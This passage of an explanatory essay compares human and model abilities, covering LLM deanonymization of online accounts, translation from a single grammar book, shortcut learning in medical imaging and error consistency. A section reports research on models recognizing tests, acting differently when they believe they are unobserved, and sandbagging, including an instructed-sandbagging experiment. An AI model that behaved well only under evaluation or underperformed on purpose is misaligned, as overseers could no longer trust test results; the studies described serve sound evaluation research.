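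To see what the model contributed, Lermen and colleagues then built a procedure without a search engine. Its task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News:

1. One model summarizes what each account reveals about its owner.
2. A program turns the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the 100 accounts closest to each profile.
3. A model reads those 100 and picks the likeliest match, or none.
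4. A stronger model checks the match and states its confidence, so that the researchers can discard doubtful ones.

With the threshold set so that 99% of accepted matches were right, the procedure found 45.1% of the people. When it stopped after the second step, it found 4.4%. An older statistical method, which researchers had used to identify anonymous Netflix customers, found 0.1%.

The procedure found a much larger share of people when it had more evidence. In another test, it had to link people's comments in a general film forum to their comments in specialist ones, using only the films they discussed. With the threshold at 90%, it found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

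The jump from 0.1% to 45.1% compares one program with another. Lermen and colleagues did not give the same profiles to human investigators, and they do not claim that the models are more perceptive than people. They say that a skilled investigator would recognize the same clues, and that the change is in the cost. People who link their accounts are also easier to find than people who are hiding. So the evidence does not show that the models are superhuman at judging whether two profiles match, although no investigator could read 89,000 accounts to find the candidates. Whether the models judge matches better than people hardly matters for privacy, because most anonymous writers were protected by the fact that nobody would spend hours identifying them.

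### Learning a language from one book

Some models can take in a million tokens at once, which is more text than anyone can keep in mind. This should make it easy for them to beat people at long-context recall, though a person can look back through the text while working. The best-known comparison of a model and a person accounted for this.

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so a model cannot have learned much of it in training. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a translation test around a roughly 500-page grammar of the language, a word list and some extra translated sentences. As a baseline, a linguist who did not speak Kalamang studied the same material and took the test.

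The score, called chrF, measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the linguist scored 57.0 when translating from English into Kalamang. The best model in the original test scored 45.8, but it could not fit the whole book into its input. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the whole book, scored 59.1 in 2024. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* reports that Google concluded the model had learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person with the same material.

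Shaw and colleagues describe 59.1 as better than human, but Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) write in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* that the models in both studies fell short of the person. They may have different results in mind, since the test ran in both directions and Google also collected human ratings. The 2.1-point lead is too small to settle whether the model beat the person, since GPT-4.1's score of 58.2 had a standard deviation of 3 points when Shaw and colleagues ran the test on it.

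*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out other weaknesses in the baseline. The test had only 50 sentences in each translation direction, most of them short and easy. The linguist could pick up Kalamang from the test while taking it. In Google's version, the person who rated the translations had written some of them.

Aycock and colleagues studied how the model had done it. They split the grammar book into its explanations of how the language works and its examples with translations, then gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper relative of Google's model. The examples and translated words made up less than a fifth of the book. The scores below use chrF++, a stricter version of the measure that also accounts for whole words and their order, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

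| Material given to the model | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

For translation from Kalamang into English, the book's examples alone worked as well as the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the examples accounted for 19.8 of the 23.4 points that the book added. Presenting the same examples more clearly, with word-by-word translations, raised the score to 33.7. The score with the whole book was 0.7 points higher, which is all that the explanations could have added.

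The explanations did help when the model had nothing else, but Aycock and colleagues attribute that gain to the Kalamang words scattered through them. Across all their prompts, the score rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. With only 100 test sentences, they could have missed a small benefit from the explanations. But most of the model's apparent success at learning grammar came from finding useful words and sentences and reusing them. A small translation program trained on the example sentences scored 34.2 points when translating into Kalamang, about the same as the model.

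The linguist was tested only with the whole book, so we don't know whether they reached a score similar to the model's by understanding the rules or, like the model, by matching examples. Shaw and colleagues provide some evidence on this from Kanuri, a language with millions of speakers in and around Nigeria but few digital resources. They scanned a 373-page grammar that had never been digitized, and had GPT-4.1 and a linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translate the same 102 sentences.

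Native speakers then read two translations, one of them by another native speaker, and chose the more natural one without knowing which was which. Other native speakers translated the translations back into English so that their meaning could be compared in a similar way. On the scale below, 100 means that judges could not tell a translation from a native speaker's.

| Translator | chrF | Naturalness | Meaning |
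|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the whole grammar | 17.7 | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4.1 with the example sentences | 19.2 | 15.4 | 28.9 |
| Linguist with the whole grammar | 19.3 | 11.5 | 26.9 |

All three also had a dictionary. The model did at least as well with the examples as with the whole book, and the linguist, who consulted the explanations carefully for every sentence, did no better than the model with examples. The differences in the judges' ratings are within the margin of error. This weakens the idea that people get much more from a grammar than models do, though the comparison involved only one linguist. It also shows that "human-level" performance can be poor, since the model matched a person who translated badly.

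Petty and colleagues tested whether a model can follow rules when it has no examples to copy, which neither language shows. They used invented languages, so training data could not help. Each pair of languages came with a list of paired rules. For example, a verb might come before its object in the first language and after it in the second, and "rutsal" in the first might be "bodnodfuwtad" in the second. The list contained everything needed for a perfect translation, and a translation counted only if every word was right.

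GPT-5 translated almost perfectly with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences, so it could use rules without examples. But its accuracy fell sharply as the grammar approached several thousand rules, about as many as a human language would need, and noticeably for sentences of more than 20 words. An unfamiliar script for the second language also lowered accuracy, and the model never produced a perfect translation when that script was Hebrew with vowel marks. Differences in word order between the two languages had no real effect.

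GPT-5's most common errors were lookup errors: it chose the wrong word from the second language's vocabulary, left a word untranslated, or omitted one. The model was given the right entry each time, and could probably have found it if looking up the word had been the whole task. Petty and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in applying a large set of rules correctly over many steps.

Some of the decline with length occurs because longer sentences give the model more chances to make a mistake. A model that handles each word correctly 97% of the time will get all of a 30-word sentence right only about 40% of the time (0.97³⁰). The effect of the grammar's size is more informative, because a larger grammar makes each lookup harder without adding steps to the translation.

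Petty and colleagues did not include a human baseline. A patient person with the list open might make few mistakes, but would take far longer. Models can clearly take in more text than people, and faster, but nobody has shown that they can do more with the text than a person who can look back at it.

### Recognizing a test

A model that picks up hints about who wrote a message may also be able to tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. Joe Needham and colleagues made the first large measurement of this ability in 2025. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts of conversations and computer tasks from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. The best AUC, a score where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which an AI agent used tools. No model beat the human baseline overall.

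Some of the cues are obvious to anyone, such as testing vocabulary, a tool for submitting an answer, and an oddly formal tone. Needham and colleagues found that models and people largely agreed about which transcripts looked real.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) updated the measurement with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the AI. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three large companies in the study did best, which suggests that later models will do better.

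The results depended on how the questions were worded. A fixed set of questions that worked well for one model understated another's AUC by up to 0.08, so the researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose a set for each model. The word "test" in a question may also suggest the idea of a test to the model and raise the transcripts' scores. An equal increase across all transcripts wouldn't change the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but an uneven one could make it wrong.

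A more serious problem was that the scores depended on which model had written the replies. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models each judge real conversations involving all six. Every judge rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Differences between the models that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the scores, though they should have accounted for none, since all the conversations were real. Regenerating the last few messages with another model did not remove the effect.

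If most of the real conversations in a collection involve Claude and most of the tests involve other models, a judge can score well by responding to Claude's style. Geirhos and colleagues described the same fault in a pneumonia detector that recognized hospitals. The reverse mixture of conversations and tests would hide a real ability. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same family of models as the judge, and offer a statistical correction for when none are available.

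A difference in the mix of tasks between test and real transcripts can mislead in the same way. In the paper's collection, 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the rest were agent tasks. A rule that labeled every chat a test and every agent task real would therefore have an AUC of about 0.60 using only the type of task. The models did much better than that, but 0.5 is too low a baseline for judging their scores.

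*EvalDetectBench* has no human baseline, and its transcripts differ from those of 2025, so the newer model scores cannot be compared with the earlier human score. Superhuman evaluation awareness remains unproven. But a model can spoil a test by recognizing it as one, even if it is no better at this than people, and many tests are barely disguised.

### Looking for recognition inside the model

Asking a model whether it is looking at a test has an obvious drawback, because it might not answer honestly. Some researchers look inside instead. At each of its layers, a model represents a text as long lists of numbers called activations. To build a simple detector, known as a linear probe, researchers average the activations for test-like prompts and subtract the average for ordinary ones:

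v = mean(a_test) − mean(a_real).

A new prompt's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the corresponding number in v. A high score means the model represents the prompt more the way it represents tests.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built several such probes for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. The best had an AUC of 0.83. The one they used for further work had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for a rule based on prompt length, 0.60 for one based on special characters, and 0.52 for a random direction. These controls make it unlikely that the probe was responding only to such simple features. However, the researchers chose the best layer using the same data they used to calculate the score, which inflates the score slightly.

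They then applied the probe to prompts from four sets of deception tests, which work properly only if the model treats the situation as real. The probe classified 37% of the prompts in one set as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the method to 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, and reported that the signal grew steadily with size. The evidence for predictable scaling is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers excluded the Qwen family of models, whose signal did not grow with size, from the main analysis because of its anomalous results. They also used the best layer of each model, and large models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score by luck.

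A probe can find a distinction that a model's responses rarely mention. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models and found a layer in each where a probe separated tests from real prompts with an AUC above 0.7. They also had each model write 3,000 responses to prompts from a test of honesty, and used GPT-5.4 to look for signs that the model thought it was being tested. For every model, at least 93.9% of responses contained none. The prompts that the probe rated most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce such signs. For four of the six models, the correlation between the probe's ratings and these signs was no stronger than with a random direction in place of the probe's.

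However, when the researchers added this direction to the activations of several models as they wrote, the models made more remarks about being tested. So the internal signal can influence what a model writes, though it rarely does so on its own.

### From recognizing a test to behaving differently

Suppose a model takes some harmful action in 1% of the situations that it treats as tests and 20% of those that it treats as real. It recognizes 90% of tests, and mistakes 10% of real situations for tests. Its rate of harm is then

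- in tests, 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%
- in real use, 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.1%

A second model that never considers whether it is in a test, and does harm 2.9% of the time everywhere, would get the same test result, so an overseer could not tell the two models apart from that figure. Weaker recognition makes the test result less misleading, but still matters. If the first model recognized 70% of tests and mistook 30% of real situations for tests, it would do harm 6.7% of the time in tests and 14.3% of the time in real situations.

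A model that decides a scenario is fake may also act recklessly because it expects no consequences, and so look more dangerous than it is. In a test of ability, it may hold back to seem less capable, which researchers call sandbagging.

A model that recognizes a test makes the result inaccurate only if it acts on that recognition. If the two rates in the example were the same, say 5%, the test would be accurate however reliably the model recognized it. *EvalDetectBench* measures only whether models can recognize a test when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly. They do not measure how often a model raises the question on its own, or what it does with the answer.

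Some models remark that they are being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on some tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. The decision was reasonable, although the remarks alone could not show that the model would have behaved differently in real use.

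Nguyen and colleagues made sure the behaviour changed by instructing Llama-3.3-70B to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer weapons. Its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83% of the loss, bringing accuracy to about 51%. Their probes could detect that a prompt looked like a test, but adjusting the model's activations along the same directions recovered less than 5% of the loss. The experiment shows how far a belief about being tested can move a score, but not how often models underperform by their own choice, because this model was following instructions.

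## Studies of medical imaging

Radiologists read scans every day, whereas nobody guesses tokens or spots AI tests for a living. Hospitals also keep archives of hundreds of thousands of images, often with each patient's age, sex, race and diagnosis, so researchers can compare what a model detects with the patient's records. Doctors also have a duty to check a model's work. *Who Is the Surgeon Now* (Yapıcı, 2026) reviewed 73 papers on AI in orthopaedics and concluded that surgeons must keep final responsibility for decisions. A doctor's review is a weaker safeguard if the model relies on something the doctor cannot see.

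### Predicting race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Their three main archives hold about 680,000 chest X-rays. The AUC on chest X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 and stayed above 0.9 when the test images came from a different archive than the training images. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, where the networks only had to tell Black patients from White ones. Radiologists had widely believed that recognizing race from a scan was almost impossible.

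Racial groups differ on average in body size, tissue density and rates of some diseases, so a network might estimate one of these and infer race from it. To test this explanation, the researchers measured how well such characteristics predicted race without an image.

| Information used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
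| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows up, left the AUC at about 0.95, although some bone may have remained. The networks also did well when all their training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. However, the AUC was only 0.75 when the training data had the same mix of diseases in each racial group, perhaps because balancing left fewer images to learn from. Still, the original network was about as accurate as usual on patients with no disease, so disease cannot be the main explanation.

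Gichoya and colleagues could not find which part of the image revealed a patient's race. Networks trained on images filtered to remove broad shapes and keep fine detail stayed accurate, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Networks could still detect race better than chance in images of 4 × 4 pixels, and they were usually almost as accurate with a ninth of the image as with the whole. The information is spread so widely that developers cannot prevent a model from detecting race just by deleting part of the image.

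This is probably the best candidate for a superhuman perceptual skill in medicine, but the shared belief that radiologists lack it is untested, and they have never had reason to practise. Pfungst learned to read head movements that spectators had missed, and a radiologist with thousands of labelled X-rays might also learn to pick up something. But practice seems unlikely to close the gap, because people could not see any anatomy in the filtered images to learn from.

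Suppose a hospital's model responds to race, and misses disease in 20% of sick White patients and 30% of sick Black patients. A radiologist who reads every X-ray independently may correct many of these misses, but cannot tell from an image that race contributed to the mistake, even if the patient's race is in the notes. The gap appears only in the totals for each group, and an auditor would need about 290 sick patients per group, with their race recorded and the correct diagnosis known, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend that developers audit performance by race, sex and age, and that image archives record race where possible.

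### Cues that people can see

Other networks have relied partly on cues that anyone could see if they knew where to look. The pneumonia detector that recognized hospitals by their metal tokens comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on a combined test set. The network scored 0.931 on that set. When it was tested on each hospital's images separately, so that knowing the hospital was no help, it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

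To confirm the cause, the researchers trained networks on samples that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana.

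The X-rays also contained clues other than the tokens. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Small differences in image processing or compression, which people might not be able to see, may explain this. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays with no errors in 6,254 images. The researchers noticed only afterwards that the emergency department's machines stored images with the colours inverted, which anyone could have seen but nobody had looked for.

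Developers of COVID-19 detectors had often taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks trained this way lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Heat maps of the most influential regions often highlighted image borders, arrows and the text that marks a patient's left or right side. Swapping these text markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the networks' predictions towards the diagnosis that each marker usually accompanied. The shift was larger than the one produced by swapping random patches of the same size.

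More careful data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in one public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

### Hip fractures and hospital routines

Information about a patient's care can also leak into an image. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same X-rays, they could identify the scanner model perfectly and predict whether the doctor had marked the scan as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. These details matter because doctors handle patients differently when they suspect a fracture. A model given only records of how the hospital had handled the scan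 predicted fractures better than the network, with an AUC of 0.89.

The researchers then built test sets in which they paired each X-ray showing a fracture with the most similar X-ray without one. The more characteristics they matched, the worse the network did.

| Characteristics matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
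| All of these and the hospital variables | 0.52 |

Matching only on age and sex would have missed the problem. An Australian network built by William Gale and colleagues kept an AUC of 0.99 after similar matching, though with fewer variables available to match, so the collapse doesn't mean that networks cannot detect fractures. The Australian network was trained on twice as many images, a larger share of which showed fractures, and it zoomed in on the hip joint instead of shrinking the whole X-ray.

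A hidden cue can mislead a doctor even when it makes the network more accurate. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a fracture, or odds of 1 to 9, and an urgent request multiplies those odds by four. The doctor knows the request was urgent and raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. If the network's warning reflects only the same urgency but the doctor treats it as new evidence, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64%. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this double counting with a formula that treats the network's output and the patient's details as independent. The formula's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap. The average loss was small, but the simulation tested a formula rather than actual doctors.

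### Diet from knee X-rays

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, traits chosen because a scan should not reveal them. ZME Science reports accuracies of 63% for beans and 73% for beer, which are hard to interpret without knowing how many patients avoided each. But according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the researchers ruled out chance, while denying that the networks had found "a hidden truth about beans or beer".

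The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken, as Hill says in Healthcare in Europe. If drinking habits varied with the year, the clinic or the patient's sex, a network could guess a patient's habits from those factors. The study is a warning against assuming that anything a network can predict has left a biological trace in the image.

The same doubt applies to predictions of race. Tests within single hospitals and across archives make scanner differences an unlikely explanation, but Gichoya and colleagues accept that many small traits combined could explain part of the result.

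### Encoding and use

Gichoya and colleagues trained their main networks to detect race, and they found no new differences in how accurately models diagnose each group. They therefore did not show that diagnostic models misuse race. They write that models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes", but this goes beyond their evidence because they measured no health outcomes.

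Researchers have tested whether a network trained only to detect disease also carries information about race, by replacing its final layer and training only the new layer to predict race. This worked, but *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why it does not show that the diagnosis depends on race. Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and predicts disease from x₁ + x₂, while x₁ − x₂ varies with race. Patients with the values (3, 1) and (1, 3) get the same disease score, 4, but a new layer could use the differences, 2 and −2, to tell their races apart.

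Glocker and colleagues ran the test on four networks. The AUC for race was 0.78 to 0.80 with a network trained to detect disease, and 0.77 to 0.79 with one trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned about race from X-rays. Even a network with random weights scored between 0.67 and 0.75. A positive result is therefore weak evidence of what a disease detector has learned, and weaker evidence of what it uses to detect disease.

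The researchers also checked whether differences in performance came from the model or from the test set. In one archive, among patients with an abnormality, the model wrongly cleared 23% of Black patients and 20% of White patients. This gap disappeared when they resampled the test set so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. A gap in detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained. The model detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after. The researchers found no strong evidence that the model used race to diagnose effusion, but their methods could have missed a weak link. Mistakes in the recorded diagnoses could also have caused the gap.

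*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes measuring how strongly models encode an attribute and how fairly they treat each group, then checking whether the two are correlated. This tests whether models use the attribute more directly than finding it encoded in a single model does.

### Masked and edited images

A more direct approach is to change the image and see whether the diagnosis changes. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognize five chest conditions in X-rays with a black rectangle over the lungs. The networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia and 0.85 for effusion, compared with 0.60 and 0.72 for simple models given only the patient's sex and year of birth and the direction of the X-ray beam. A radiology resident who examined images with the lungs hidden found only 2 of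 the 35 conditions present, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

The networks had trained on tens of thousands of masked images, while the resident had trained on none. There was the same imbalance when a text-only model outscored radiology residents. A test of networks trained on complete X-rays is better evidence of what networks rely on. Those networks did better when the researchers removed the lungs from the images than when they removed everything else. Some of what lay outside the lungs, such as the heart, was legitimate evidence, but some was not. For example, one network rated an enlarged heart as more likely when the X-ray showed a pacemaker.

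Even when a network appears to rely on the right part of an image, it may be using a feature that isn't a sign of disease. Networks trained to detect glaucoma in photographs of the eye did little better than chance without the optic disc, the part that doctors examine, which suggested that they relied on the disc. But when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of a network trained on discs alone rose to 1. The network was responding to the size of that area, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma.

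*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that adds a chosen finding, such as a lung mass, to a real X-ray. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. The researchers added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and gave them to existing diagnostic models. Every model also raised its estimates for findings that the researchers had not asked the tool to add. In Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised these other estimates by 20 to 58 percentile points.

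Part of that rise may be justified. The tool often enlarged the heart when prompted to change something else, including in 92% of images where it was prompted to add fluid in the lungs. Some diseases also occur together, so a doctor who saw one might reasonably suspect another. But the effect was large and extended to unrelated findings such as hernia, which suggests that the models partly respond to general signs of illness.

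Automated detectors do not yet offer an easier way to find shortcuts. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods for detecting them in a model's internal representation of an image. Three methods flagged a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. Of the other ten, only three or four flagged race in models applied to one large X-ray archive.

### Results at new hospitals

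If a model depends on a local cue, removing the cue should help it work elsewhere, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Zech and colleagues balanced the pneumonia rates across the original hospitals, the score at those hospitals predicted the score in Indiana well, but the Indiana score was only 0.732. Their network trained on all the unbalanced data exploited the difference between hospitals, yet it scored 0.815 in Indiana, probably because it had many more training images. These scores are imprecise because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

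Sourget and colleagues tested their networks on a second archive. The networks trained on the lungs alone scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on the five chest conditions, while those trained on complete images scored between 0.56 and 0.72. Removing the area around the lungs had removed useful evidence along with the shortcuts.

Cooke and colleagues added edited images to a model's training data, and its AUC at outside hospitals improved for five of six findings. But the model also began to miss one finding when another was present. Ark+, which was trained on much larger collections, did better on most tasks at those hospitals even though it had failed the editing test. A large, varied training set can apparently make up for some reliance on shortcuts.

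A model that performs well at a new hospital may still be using shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets. If either feature is correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a model can use it to score well on both without detecting the disease.

### Harm to patients

Nearly all of this evidence comes from stored images. Researchers can use them to show that a model misses more disease in one group than another, or that its score depends on the scanner, but not whether doctors would have caught the errors or whether patients would have fared worse. Yapıcı found that most of the orthopaedic studies were retrospective and that few had measured the effect of AI on actual care. Studies in which doctors read scans with and without AI help come closer to measuring that effect. Badgeley and colleagues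 cite one in which a fracture detector raised doctors' AUC from 0.84 to 0.89, but an average gain like that can hide a loss for some patients.

Tests on archived images can also miss harm, because the diagnoses in archives usually come from doctors' reports. If doctors overlook a disease more often in one group, a model that misses the same cases will be marked correct.

Zech and colleagues describe another way stored images can mislead. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung come from patients who already have a chest tube to treat it. A model that relies on the tube could score well on archives from any hospital but miss the collapsed lung of a new emergency patient who has no tube yet.

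## Comparisons of the mistakes that people and models make

A doctor who checks a model's diagnoses will catch more of its mistakes if the doctor and the model misdiagnose different patients. Their accuracy scores don't show how much their mistakes overlap. If each misreads 20 of the same 100 scans, they may have misread the same 20 or 20 entirely different ones. Shared mistakes are also better evidence than equal scores that a person and a model use the same method, because if they do, they should find the same cases hard.

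### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this overlap called error consistency. It starts from the agreement that chance would produce. If two test-takers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on p₁p₂ of the questions and both wrong on (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so their expected agreement is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

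Error consistency, written κ, compares this with c_obs, the share of questions on which they were in fact both right or both wrong:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

It is 1 if they always succeed and fail together, 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that. Two test-takers who each score 80% have an expected agreement of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. On 100 questions, three possible results are:

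| Observed agreement | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 64 | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.72 | 66 | 6 | 28 | 0.125 |
| 0.92 | 76 | 16 | 8 | 0.75 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more concrete meaning. Two equally accurate test-takers would have a κ of 0.75 if one copied the other's result, right or wrong, on three quarters of the questions and answered the rest independently.

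The measure works badly when accuracies differ. If a person scores 95% and a model 60%, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 35% of the questions, so κ cannot exceed 0.15 even if the model fails every question that the person fails. If one of them makes no mistakes, κ is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy. Error consistency is therefore least informative about a model that is far more accurate than people on a task.

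A high κ does not prove that two test-takers use the same method. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann treat consistent errors as necessary for a shared method but not sufficient. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that follow different steps but always produce the same list. A badly blurred photograph may also cause two different methods to fail. "Necessary" is a little strong, because a person who slips at random would not make the same mistakes twice, even using the same method. A low κ between a person and a model is therefore stronger evidence of different methods if two people have a high κ with each other.

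### Texture, shape and distorted images

People and image networks both recognize about 96% of ordinary photographs when they choose from broad categories such as "dog" and "chair", which leaves few mistakes to compare. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore mainly used line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. Sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified the same images.

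On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the average κ was 0.33 between pairs of people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system, had no higher κ with people, but its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.71. The networks made much the same mistakes as each other, but mostly different ones from people. More accurate networks made mistakes more like people's on silhouettes, but not on these pictures or on line drawings.

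The pictures with conflicting shapes and textures came from a well-known 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and another team. When a picture combined the shape of an aeroplane with the texture of a clock, people tended to answer "aeroplane" and networks tended to answer "clock". Many researchers concluded that people rely on shape and networks on texture.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found three faults in the design. The "texture" often included colours and pieces of outline. The texture also covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more of it to respond to. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

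Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from images at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt local shape, they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which leaves the texture within each piece intact. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept only 28% of its accuracy, while people kept 76%. Such a large drop is hard to explain if the network relied mainly on texture. The same design with modern training kept 62%, so much of the difference from people came from the training.

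Their other main result is weaker. The basic network kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed the texture, but by the researchers' measurements the filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffling removed more than 80% of the shape. Comparing the accuracy lost in each case is therefore not a fair way to judge how much the network relied on texture and on shape.

Later models make mistakes that are somewhat more like people's. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared 52 models with people on 17 kinds of distorted image. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the data, the model most consistent with people had learned from pictures paired with text, and Burgert and colleagues also found that such models resembled people most. But people were still more consistent with each other than any model was with them. Part of that gap may come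 from how κ is calculated, because κ can be higher when two accuracies are closer, and people's accuracies were closer to each other's than to the models'.

The rankings below the top model are unreliable. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 images, the uncertainty range for a single κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the whole gap between people and machines. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten models except the first could have ranked second.

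Models that combine vision and language also show both progress and differences from people. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that recent models describe scenes much as people do, including scenes that older models described far worse than people. This similarity is in what the models get right, so it does not establish that their remaining mistakes resemble people's. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared mistakes on six tests of reading charts and found that every model's pattern of errors matched people's much less well than people's patterns matched each other's. GPT-4V, now an old model, came closest.

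### Exam questions that people and models find hard

Exam boards measure a question's difficulty by testing it on students. Like a keystone set, this measurement applies to a model only if the model tends to make mistakes where people do.

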